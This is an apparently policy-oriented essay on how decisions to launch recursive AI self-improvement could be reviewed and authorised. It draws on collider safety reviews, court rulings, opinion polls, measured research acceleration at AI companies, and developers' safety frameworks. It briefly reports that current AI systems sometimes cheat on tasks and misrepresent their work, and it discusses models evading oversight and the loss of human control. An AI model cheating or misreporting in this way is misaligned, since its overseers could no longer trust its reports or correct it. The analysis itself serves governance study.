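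People who share a risk do not always speak up about it either. The astronaut Mike Mullane recalled that he and his colleagues were "terrified of saying anything that might jeopardize our place in line to space", even though their own lives depended on the shuttle.

Insiders' knowledge is a strong reason to include them on a panel, but it gives little reason to exclude everyone else. The physicists Kent and Calogero had no part in the experiments, but they understood the arguments well enough to find faults in them.

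### Remedies and the evidence for them

According to *The Black Hole Case*, Calogero proposed that a "blue team" assess the risk as objectively as possible while a "red team" tries to prove that the experiment is dangerous. The reviews of RHIC came close to testing this idea by accident. The Brookhaven panel and Dar and colleagues, who worked at a rival laboratory, each pointed out a gap in the other's argument, and Kent then found more gaps in both arguments.

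This is good evidence that adversaries find errors, but the search depended on volunteers. Paying a red team would make it more reliable, if the laboratory could not dismiss the team's members or tie their pay to the result. The team would also have to report to someone who could act on its findings. Despite the criticism, Brookhaven extended RHIC's ten-year programme, began colliding copper and uranium, and greatly increased the number of collisions. By early 2016 it had commissioned no new safety assessment, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*.

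If a third party chose the reviewers, the project could not select its own. In the 1990s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission studied whether outside bodies should regulate the Department of Energy, which owns Brookhaven and largely regulates its own laboratories. The commission concluded that this would "eliminate the inherent conflict of interest", but the proposal stalled. The commission was also recommending itself for the job, so a third party can have interests of its own. And if the third party chose only particle physicists, their shared assumptions would go unchallenged. It would do better to include people from neighbouring sciences and from risk analysis, or even, as Johnson would prefer, to leave the final judgement to a court.

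Published dissents would at least show decision-makers when a panel was divided. The nearest evidence from medicine is discouraging. In the study of highly cited trials, results favoured the sponsor about as often when the full protocol was available as when it was not. But only 50 trials lacked an available protocol, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Openness did help at Brookhaven, where Kent could find the errors because the panel had published its reasoning. Publication seems to help most when someone outside the panel has the time and motive to read closely. Dissenters may also need anonymity, as the example of Calogero's unnamed colleagues suggests.

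Rules on later employment would stop reviewers from taking a post at the laboratory for some years after judging its work. Such a rule would have made Giddings choose between his study and his visit to CERN, and CERN might then have lost its best safety argument. The rule therefore has a serious drawback in a small field. It makes more sense where many people could do the review, or where reviewers might expect large salaries afterwards, as evaluators working inside AI companies might.

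Physicists developed another remedy for their own experiments, which is to analyse the data "blind". In one search for free quarks, the measured charges matched the predicted values extremely well. The match disappeared when researchers reanalysed the data with a random number added, which they removed only after finishing every calculation. This is a single case, but it shows that expectations can influence even calculations, and that a simple precaution can prevent this.

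A safety panel could use this method by settling its assumptions and calculations before learning whether the result met the limit. Brookhaven's panel had no such safeguard when it refined its calculation and made its bounds ten times tighter. The refinement may be sound, but the panel could see at every step whether the result was rising or falling.

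## Court rulings and surveys: who may accept a risk for everyone?

Better panels could make safety reviews more reliable, but they would not give reviewers the right to accept a risk for everyone. People who believed that colliders threatened their lives contested that right in court. None of them won, and most of the judges concluded that someone else should decide the question.

### The collider lawsuits

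Walter Wagner, whose letter to *Scientific American* had set off the dispute over RHIC, sued in San Francisco and New York to stop the collider, and both courts dismissed his claims. In 2008 he and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued over the LHC in Hawaii. Others sued in Europe. *The Black Hole Case* describes two of those cases, one in Switzerland and one at the European Court of Human Rights.

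| Court | What the objectors wanted | Why they lost |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss court, 2008 | An order against CERN | A treaty gives CERN immunity in Switzerland |
| European Court of Human Rights, 2008 | Urgent measures to halt the LHC | The court refused in a short email, without reasons |
| US district court in Hawaii, 2008 | An environmental study before the LHC ran | No jurisdiction |
| US appeals court, 2010 | A reversal of the Hawaii ruling | No standing |
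| German Constitutional Court, 2010 | An order that Germany press CERN to limit the LHC's energy | No coherent account of the danger |

The Hawaii case relied on a law that requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions" in advance. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii considered how much the United States had paid towards the LHC and how much control it had. The country had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and had only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. She therefore dismissed the case, about two weeks after the first beam had circulated. The government had given her CERN's safety report, but she did not assess it. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" and that it belonged in the political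 process.

That process offered Wagner very little. American voters could have pressed Congress to withhold future funding, but their government had no vote on whether the collider ran. Even if Wagner had won the case, the law would have required agencies only to study the danger, not to avoid it.

The appeals court dismissed the case for a different reason. Anyone who sues in an American federal court needs standing, which means showing that they have suffered an injury or face a credible threat of one, that the defendant's conduct is causing it, and that a ruling would probably help. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that Wagner met none of these conditions. He had only a "speculative fear of future harm". The US government did not control CERN, and Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so no order would have bound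 CERN.

The points about CERN are hard to dispute. The first ground is more troubling, because whether a fear is speculative depends on the science, which the judges did not examine. A brief for a group of physicists, summarised by the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), also argued that Wagner had no "particularized injury", meaning one specific to him. The judges did not rely on this argument. If they had, it would have been harder to sue over a danger to everyone than over a danger to one person.

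#### Germany's test for apocalyptic risks

The German case came closest to a ruling on the risk itself. The complainant, a German living in Zurich, wanted her government to use its position at CERN to limit the LHC to energies that older colliders had reached, at least until someone had disproved the danger by experiment. After two lower courts refused her request, she turned to the Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010).

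It declined to hear her complaint but explained what the constitutional right to life requires. The greater the possible harm, the less probable it has to be before the state must act. Scientists must be able to rule out an apocalyptic disaster for practical purposes. If experts are discussing a comprehensible way for one to happen, or cannot fully rule it out, the state must take precautions and end any part it has in the activity. Some uncertainty remains even when there is no reasonable doubt, and all citizens have to bear it as part of living in a scientific society.

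The complainant failed because she could not offer a "coherent account of how her fears would come about", in the translation given by *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). Part of her argument involved an "atto-quasar", an idea that she acknowledged nobody had published or worked out even in outline. The judges held that the size of the feared disaster did not excuse her from explaining how it would happen, because otherwise anyone could stop any research by inventing a warning to fit it.

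The judges checked that the government had assessed the risk. They did not rule on the physics, which they said courts cannot do, but noted that most scientists thought the scenario had been refuted, while the minority claimed only that nobody had refuted it. A later challenge in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia also failed. According to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, the court's announcement cited CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008 as showing that a hazard was "impossible". This was a conclusion about the physics, but it came from reports that CERN had commissioned on its own machine.

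The German test sets a very strict standard of safety, but the objector must first show that the danger is worth investigating. An objector to recursive self-improvement might find that easier, because well-known researchers have published accounts of how people could lose control of such a process, and OpenAI has acknowledged the possibility. But the Bundesverfassungsgericht left open whether Germany's duty to protect people covers dangers from an international organisation it belongs to, so the duty may well not extend to a foreign company.

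### Judging the review instead of the physics

Eric Johnson argues in *The Black Hole Case* that courts should not avoid such cases just because the science is too difficult for them. An American judge can halt an activity until a trial if the objectors raise "serious questions" and have much more to lose than the defendant. The possible destruction of the world easily meets the second condition. The first is harder to judge because the hearing can take place ten days after the defendant receives notice, which is too soon for any judge to check Giddings and Mangano's black-hole study. Judges often ask whether other scientists accept an expert's theory, but the objectors here claim that those scientists have misjudged the risk of their own experiment.

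Johnson therefore proposes that judges examine how far they can trust the review. He suggests four areas to look at:

- **The theory.** Judges would ask how new it is, how quickly it is changing, and whether earlier assurances based on it had to be withdrawn.
- **The work.** They would consider how long the argument is, how many untested assumptions it makes and how good its data are. Giddings and Mangano relied on eight white dwarfs, for example, and for five of them cited observations from a single paper.
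- **The group.** They would look for signs that reviewers had avoided unwelcome evidence or that colleagues had discouraged dissent.
- **The interests.** They would ask what the reviewers stood to gain and who could influence them.

Unlike outside critics, courts can order a laboratory to hand over documents and can question its staff under oath, which might reveal doubts that physicists had kept to themselves. Accident investigators already study organisations in this way. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up, they concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam that struck the shuttle.

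Johnson also found a legal precedent for acting on a small risk. In 1946 an American appeals court considered a coal mine whose operations might have sent a mountainside sliding onto a railway. A landslide was unlikely to hit a train, but the judges ruled that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that principle would also forbid running the trains, since they too put lives at risk.

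#### Objections to Johnson's tests

Johnson recognises that if judges stopped everything they could not understand, frivolous objectors could control them like "marionettes" and halt any sufficiently complicated research. He also accepts that "scientists have been wrong before" could be used against every experiment, so he wants judges to be especially sceptical when a theory is new or disputed.

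Even with this limited scepticism, laboratories could be penalised for honestly correcting their reasoning. Johnson counts the arguments CERN abandoned against the laboratory, but CERN stopped relying on Hawking radiation because it had found a stronger argument without it. A laboratory that never revised its reasoning would do better on this test, though it might deserve less trust.

Evidence about how a group thinks is also easy to over-interpret. At a talk at CERN, the physicist John Ellis asked people to raise their hands if they thought microscopic black holes would be stable, then reminded them that he was holding a laser. Johnson takes this as a sign that dissent was unwelcome, although he notes that Ellis was laughing. One could probably find a similar anecdote at any large laboratory.

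A more basic problem is that a biased panel can still be right. Johnson's tests measure how much a safety review is worth as evidence, not how dangerous the experiment is, so they give a judge better grounds for ordering a new, independent review than for banning the experiment. That would have been useful at Brookhaven, where a judge could have seen, without understanding strangelets, that the laboratory had withdrawn part of its safety argument but kept its permission.

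None of this helps if the court has no power over the laboratory. Johnson thinks a court in Illinois could have claimed jurisdiction over CERN, because a laboratory near Chicago does some of the LHC's computing. AI companies would be easier to sue, since they have no treaty immunity. The legal commentary *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* points out that any court might be expected to have jurisdiction, since the end of the world would affect every country. If so, objectors could go from country to country until they found a judge who agreed with them, and that judge would decide for everyone.

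### The problem of consent

The simplest rule, that everyone who bears a risk must agree to it, cannot settle whether to launch an AI process, because people could veto both launching and waiting, and one of the two has to happen. Nobody could ask eight billion people, and even if only one in a million objected, there would be 8,000 vetoes, so the rule would block almost any risky project. It would also block delay, because someone with a fatal illness that advanced AI might cure could veto waiting.

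No one can ask future people whether they accept a risk, and the decision may determine whether they are born. A government can appoint someone to speak for them, as Wales has done with its Future Generations Commissioner. Such a person could make sure decision-makers considered future generations, but would have to guess what those generations would want.

People accept some risks from strangers without being asked. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, and one common justification is that most people impose similar risks on each other and share the benefits of transport. The German judges argued similarly that all citizens must bear some leftover uncertainty. This reasoning is much weaker when only a few companies can create the risk and they collect most of the profit.

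#### States

CERN's member states consented to the LHC. Each has one vote on CERN's council, which takes most decisions by simple majority. In 2008 the 20 member states had about 7% of the world's population, and the eleven smallest, enough for a majority, had just over 1%. People in other countries would have shared in a disaster, but their governments had no vote.

A treaty open to all countries would be fairer, but if each state had one vote, Tuvalu would have as much say as India. Some governments also do not represent their own people. States are still hard to replace, because they can make binding agreements and enforce them against companies.

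#### Majorities

A worldwide referendum would count people equally, but a majority that voted to launch would still risk the lives of the people who voted against it. Majority rule is easier to accept when the losing side can campaign to reverse the decision, which nobody could do after a launch.

Many constitutions also protect some rights from majorities. The Bundesverfassungsgericht based its standard on the right to life, so an experiment would have to meet that standard even if most people supported it. Requiring two-thirds or three-quarters of the vote would protect the minority better than a simple majority would, but there is no obvious reason to choose one of these figures over the other.

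#### Deliberative assemblies

In a deliberative assembly, ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence and question experts before making a recommendation. Members can learn far more about a risk than most voters would. The board of residents that considered Harvard's DNA experiments worked in much the same way.

Such assemblies cannot represent everyone, however. If organisers chose 100 people at random from the whole world, there would be about a 37% chance that none came from a given group of 80 million. The organisers could also influence the outcome through their choice of experts. Nobody outside the assembly would have authorised its members to risk other people's lives. An assembly is therefore better suited to finding out what conditions informed people would set than to giving permission.

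### What researchers and the public say

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had worked at one before, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

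That is 80% of those interviewed, but it doesn't show that 80% of AI researchers agree. The interviewers invited 182 people, and only 14% accepted. They found some invitees by searching for papers on terms such as "recursive self-improvement", and others at relevant workshops or through personal recommendations. People who already think about a danger are probably more likely to call it urgent. Even for a random sample of 25, the 95% confidence interval would be about 59% to 93%.

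The researchers were split on whether regulators should set red lines, although almost all favoured measures to make AI development more transparent. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that "should trigger a big response by AI developers or governments". A "big response" could mean anything from a public report to a complete halt, so two people who both support red lines might want very different rules.

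Polls of the public show more directly how much the wording matters. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed about 2,300 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules. It found that 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, while 60% supported a ban on developing AI that is smarter than humans. So at least a quarter of the sample wanted proof of safety but did not support a ban.

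In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The 64% combines people who might approve a launch after a convincing safety case with people who would refuse whatever the evidence, so a government cannot learn from it which conditions would satisfy them.

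In a Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted faster development even if that meant fewer rules. This is good evidence that Americans will accept some delay in return for safety. But the question was about AI in general, and data security is a much more familiar worry than losing control of a self-improving system.

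None of these questions gave a probability of catastrophe or described what a successful launch might achieve, so the answers don't show whether people would accept a 1% chance of extinction in return for cures for most diseases, or how long they would wait for a smaller risk. The United States and Britain, where the questions were asked, have only about 5% of the world's population.

Polls are more useful for checking a developer's claim that the public already supports it. The 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for "strong public buy-in" before anyone builds it, and these results make it hard to argue that either country has such support. A favourable poll would be much weaker evidence of consent, because respondents would not have been told what they were agreeing to and could not agree for anyone else.

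People can also object to a launch only if they know it is being considered. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave clear answers when asked the narrower question of whether companies would release models that can speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the circumstances.

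## Measurements inside AI companies: does self-improvement have a starting moment?

People can authorise a launch, or object to one, only if they can tell when it is about to happen. With a collider this is easy, because the laboratory chooses the day the beams first meet. AI companies are automating their research one task at a time, and no single day marks the launch. Measurements from inside these companies track this automation, but they differ on how much of the work AI does and how much faster progress has become.

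### How much of the research AI does

In May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer now adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

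A simple model shows how large the overstatement could be. Suppose an engineer spends half the day coding and half on other work, and every project needs fixed amounts of both. Even if coding took no time, the engineer could finish only twice as many projects, and so produce twice as much code. An eightfold rise means engineers are producing code they would once have skipped, or AI has sped up their other work too. Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, has used this kind of reasoning to interpret Anthropic's figure, though he notes that some colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Anthropic's own examples include code that engineers would have skipped. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of error. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years.

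Staff estimates are no more reliable. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its best model as they would without AI. The company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In an experiment from early 2025, AI tools made software developers take 19% longer on their tasks. METR (2026) later found that some of the same developers worked about 18% faster with AI, but the margin of error ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. The true gain could be much larger, because the sample may have missed the developers and tasks that benefit most.

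A better measure for a launch decision is how much work AI does without close supervision. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. So a rule that applied once AI did half the work would already have covered Anthropic if the work counted was code, but not if it was work done with little supervision.

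### Where people still lead

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. In one such test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 its model made the code three times as fast, and by April 2026 a newer model made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

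Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to what the researcher had done 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 others, where the researcher had chosen well, the judging copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

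Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 also fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They add that today's AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, which is a bad sign for plans to supervise AI research by reading AI reports.

Anthropic argues that progress can speed up even if its models never become good at choosing research directions, because AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas. It says most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well. In the April project, AI agents designed every experiment and closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

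### How much faster progress has become

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. The AP (2026) left out this limit when it reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

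The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines many tests of AI ability. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

That guess matters because progress can speed up for other reasons, such as a new kind of model, even if people do all the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

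Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. He adds that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Even the full evidence might not settle the question, since METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations.

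Tests of ability are also becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. METR could say only that one of Anthropic's models completed tasks that take people "at least" 16 hours, because METR was running out of longer tasks to give it.

### The sceptical case

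Some people doubt that self-improvement could cause sudden change. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that intelligence helps people choose the right experiment but does not make the experiment run faster. Luuk simulated agents that learn by testing hypotheses, with each physical test taking 100 times as long as a digital one. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis still needed about 900 units of time in the physical setting, compared with about nine in the digital one.

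Luuk acknowledges that this argument is weaker for purely digital work, and AI research is mostly digital. The bottleneck he describes would therefore slow a self-improving system's progress in medicine or manufacturing more than it would slow the self-improvement itself. AI research also has some slow steps. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, although developers can also keep improving a finished model.

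AI may also expand the research workforce too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The central estimates for the returns to research effort are all above 1, the point at which progress would accelerate. But for two of the three subfields studied, the 90% intervals extend down to 0.73 and 0.38, so the data do not rule out fading progress.

Another objection is that people still set the goals. If people have to do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most ten times as fast. Anthropic has already met such a limit because its engineers cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Such limits are a good reason to doubt that progress will become almost instantaneous while people remain involved. But a tenfold acceleration would be enormous, and a company in a race has the most to gain from removing whichever human step slows it down.

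Finally, sceptics say that the term is vague and useful for marketing. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic published its account while preparing to sell shares to the public, and Conitzer lists start-ups with names such as Recursive and Ricursive Intelligence. He doubts that a company would advertise by describing how much damage its product could do, but investors may take a warning about danger as evidence of power. METR's assessment is a better reply to the charge of marketing, because METR took no payment from Anthropic and still found a large acceleration.

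The complaint about vagueness is fair. Ord's broad definition would include work that humans still do almost entirely, and Chan and colleagues admit that even an intelligence explosion is "tricky" to define precisely. This is a reason to choose a clearer definition, but it doesn't show that the process is harmless.

### Where to draw a line

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. Conitzer suggests that people could create a sharp decision by drawing a red line. Drink-driving laws already do this. Nobody becomes dangerous at one exact level of alcohol, but drivers and police know what counts as an offence because the limit is fixed. A line for AI could be equally artificial, as long as developers reach it before the danger and can tell when they are about to cross it.

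The simplest way to mark the start of self-improvement would be to set a threshold for the share of research work that AI does without people. Anthropic's figures show that this share depends on what counts as work. A high threshold could also come much too late or much too early, because most of the possible acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, research can go up to ten times as fast, but at 99% the limit is a hundred times.

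A line based on the speed of progress is closer to what worries people, because faster progress leaves less time to respond. Anthropic's safety policy includes such a line, at twice the fastest pace that the company sustained before AI contributed much. But nobody can measure the pace precisely or immediately. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public report that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the line, though it agreed that the models' catastrophic risks were low. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks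 Anthropic has crossed it. A line based on speed can therefore warn people that something has changed, but is a poor way to decide when a company must ask for permission.

A third approach defines the launch as the moment a company stops requiring human approval before a new model starts building its successor. This is a deliberate choice, and an inspector could check whether the company has made it. Requiring approval also limits how fast the process can run. Ord's result on generation times implies that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date if each generation waits a week for a decision. In Luuk's digital simulations, compulsory authorisations reduced a highly intelligent agent's speed advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

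This line has weaknesses too. People may approve whatever the AI recommends. Also, a developer that constantly updates one model has no obvious generations, so the rule would have to define which updates count as a new model.

The fourth possibility is to look at a system's configuration, meaning what it can change, how much computing power it controls and who can stop it. Krystal Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks which configurations need stronger safeguards than routine AI development. Inspectors could check a configuration before anyone switches the system on. But a rule based on configuration would also need a minimum scale. Conitzer, using an ordinary account, asked an AI to train a language model from scratch and then improve it. The AI did both with almost no help, but the resulting model was tiny and harmless.

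#### The October working group

Conitzer's working group at the FAR.AI event in October 2026 had similar trouble defining RSI. Its members soon realised that they had to agree on a definition before they could list conditions for going ahead. They asked whether RSI included a process in which AI greatly speeds up the work but people still do some steps, which Conitzer thinks is already happening. They also asked whether it would count as RSI if people only supplied hardware and approved the AI's proposals.

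Conitzer attributes the members' differing conditions to the different outcomes they imagined, and those outcomes also affect the choice of line. Someone who expects a more powerful version of today's AI could reasonably rely on stronger computer security and human approval. If the AI would control factories and robots, reviewers would also need to limit what it could do in the physical world. If it would think in ways that people cannot follow, their approval would offer little protection, so the line would have to come before such a system existed.

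### Removing one approval at a time

Suppose a developer begins with people approving five kinds of decision, and removes one approval every three months. A regulator has four possible lines:

- **Share of work:** AI does at least 80% of the research without human approval.
- **Speed:** Progress is at least twice as fast as before.
- **Configuration:** AI can start a full-scale training run by itself.
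- **Approval between generations:** A new model can start building its successor without a person's consent.

The figures in this table are invented.

| Month | Approval the developer removes | Share of work AI does without approval | Speed of progress | Line crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each change to the code | 60% | 1.3 times | None |
| 3 | Each experiment | 85% | 1.7 times | Share of work |
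| 6 | Each new research question | 95% | 2.2 times | Speed |
| 9 | Each full-scale training run | 99% | 3 times | Configuration |
| 12 | Letting a new model build the next one | 100% | 4 times | Approval between generations |

The four definitions identify four different steps, with nine months between the first and the last. In practice, the developer might learn that it had crossed the speed line much later than the table suggests. If it needed six months of data to confirm that progress had doubled, it would find out in month 12, when it was removing the last approval.

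A developer could also cross the lines in a different order. It might let each new model start work on its successor automatically while people still checked every line of code. It would then cross the approval line first, with most of the research still under human control. Another developer might formally keep all five approvals but give its staff only a minute for each one. It would never cross the approval line, though it might still cross the speed line.

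Removing the final approval is the best candidate for the launch, because it ends the last scheduled chance to stop. But by month 12, a year has passed since anyone at the company had to check the code, and six months since anyone had to choose a research question. Reviewers who waited until then would have to rely largely on the AI's own account of what it built. To make an informed decision, they would need to start by month 3, while people were still choosing the research questions and approving the training runs.

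## Company records: how AI developers decide at present

A developer that reached month 3 of that timetable today would conduct its own review. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that lists the AI abilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic calls its framework voluntary, and all three companies write and revise their own.

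### Where each company draws the line

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Under it, models cross the threshold for automated AI research if they can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if progress reaches twice its earlier pace, which the policy calls "dramatic acceleration". For this second route, Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and expect the trend to lead to still faster progress. Doubling the pace is a demanding test. If a normal year's improvements are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the pace must bring the equivalent of an 81-fold increase, because the second ninefold gain multiplies the first.

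OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets two levels for a model's ability to do AI research. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either by "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or by new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months.

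Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) also has two levels. At the first, the use of AI has "substantially" sped up progress compared with the past. At the second, AI can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

A company could therefore cross one of these thresholds and still be far from another. The twofold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic is close to Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's. Nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell whether that company would count it as substantial.

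OpenAI's speed test would also give a late warning. Three months at the Critical pace would bring as much progress as 15 months did in 2024. The superhuman scientist criterion is meant to give an earlier warning, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* says OpenAI has not explained how such an agent would differ from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks.

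### What follows, and who decides

| Company | What crossing the line requires | Who decides | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A published risk report, with outside review if it is heavily redacted | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and a trust must approve in some cases |
| OpenAI | At Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | The chief executive or a deputy | The board |
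| Google DeepMind | A safety case before external or high-risk internal use | "The appropriate governance function" | Not stated |

OpenAI has the strictest wording. At the Critical level, it must "halt further development" until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. Google DeepMind requires a safety case for some uses of a model but not for "further development", so it could keep training a model that had crossed the threshold.

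Anthropic plans to strengthen its security and keep central records of all critical AI development, which AI would search for signs of trouble. Its recommendations for the whole industry go much further and include controls that its own chief executive could not get around, but it writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay its own work if it has a clear lead, or if every close rival has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match. It says only that it might pause in other cases.

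All three companies leave the first decision to insiders. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders studies the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a deputy appoints its members for one-year terms, so a member who often recommends delay needs the person she is delaying to reappoint her. The chief executive or deputy can also decide without the group, because it has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse the decision if it learns of the problem in time. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the company's new governance section as thin and does not name the people who decide.

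Anthropic's board shares some oversight with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. The board and the trust must both approve a risk report if Anthropic's argument depends heavily on the claim that rivals' models would create much of the danger anyway. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, and the board and the trust learn of it afterwards. The trust can ask for an outside review and must approve the reviewers.

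This is better protection against a hand-picked panel than the collider laboratories had, but the review may come too late. Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. If it recognises that a new internal model poses much greater risks, it promises to publish an analysis within 30 days. If staff began using the model between risk reports, Anthropic considers in the next report whether that decision was reasonable. Reviewing decisions afterwards is a sensible way to improve ordinary ones, but it cannot replace a go/no-go review before an irreversible step.

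### How the promises changed

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy, of September 2023, committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two in March 2025. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, dropping the general commitment to pause.

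Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Whether it is right depends on how rivals would respond. Even if it is, people had relied on the old promise. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says some had made important decisions because of it.

Anthropic has also changed the threshold since. In April 2026 it clarified that a doubling meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice each researcher's output. In July it decided that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet the acceleration test, even if progress was much faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic argues that in this case the trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

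The July change makes sense for a test of speed, but a reviewer also needs to know whether Anthropic's staff still understand how their models are built, which a test of speed doesn't measure. If AI does 95% of the research but progress stays steady because new ideas have become harder to find, Anthropic might not have crossed its threshold, even though its staff could already have lost track of how the models are built.

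OpenAI's 2025 framework put self-improvement in a separate category from other kinds of autonomous behaviour. Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its framework since May 2024. The latest adds a lower threshold, which a model reaches when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of control.

### A safety case for a system that is never released

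A safety case starts from one main claim, such as "this system can do our research for three months without causing a catastrophe". The developer divides this into smaller claims that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each. A reviewer can then look for the weakest claim instead of having to judge a long report as a whole.

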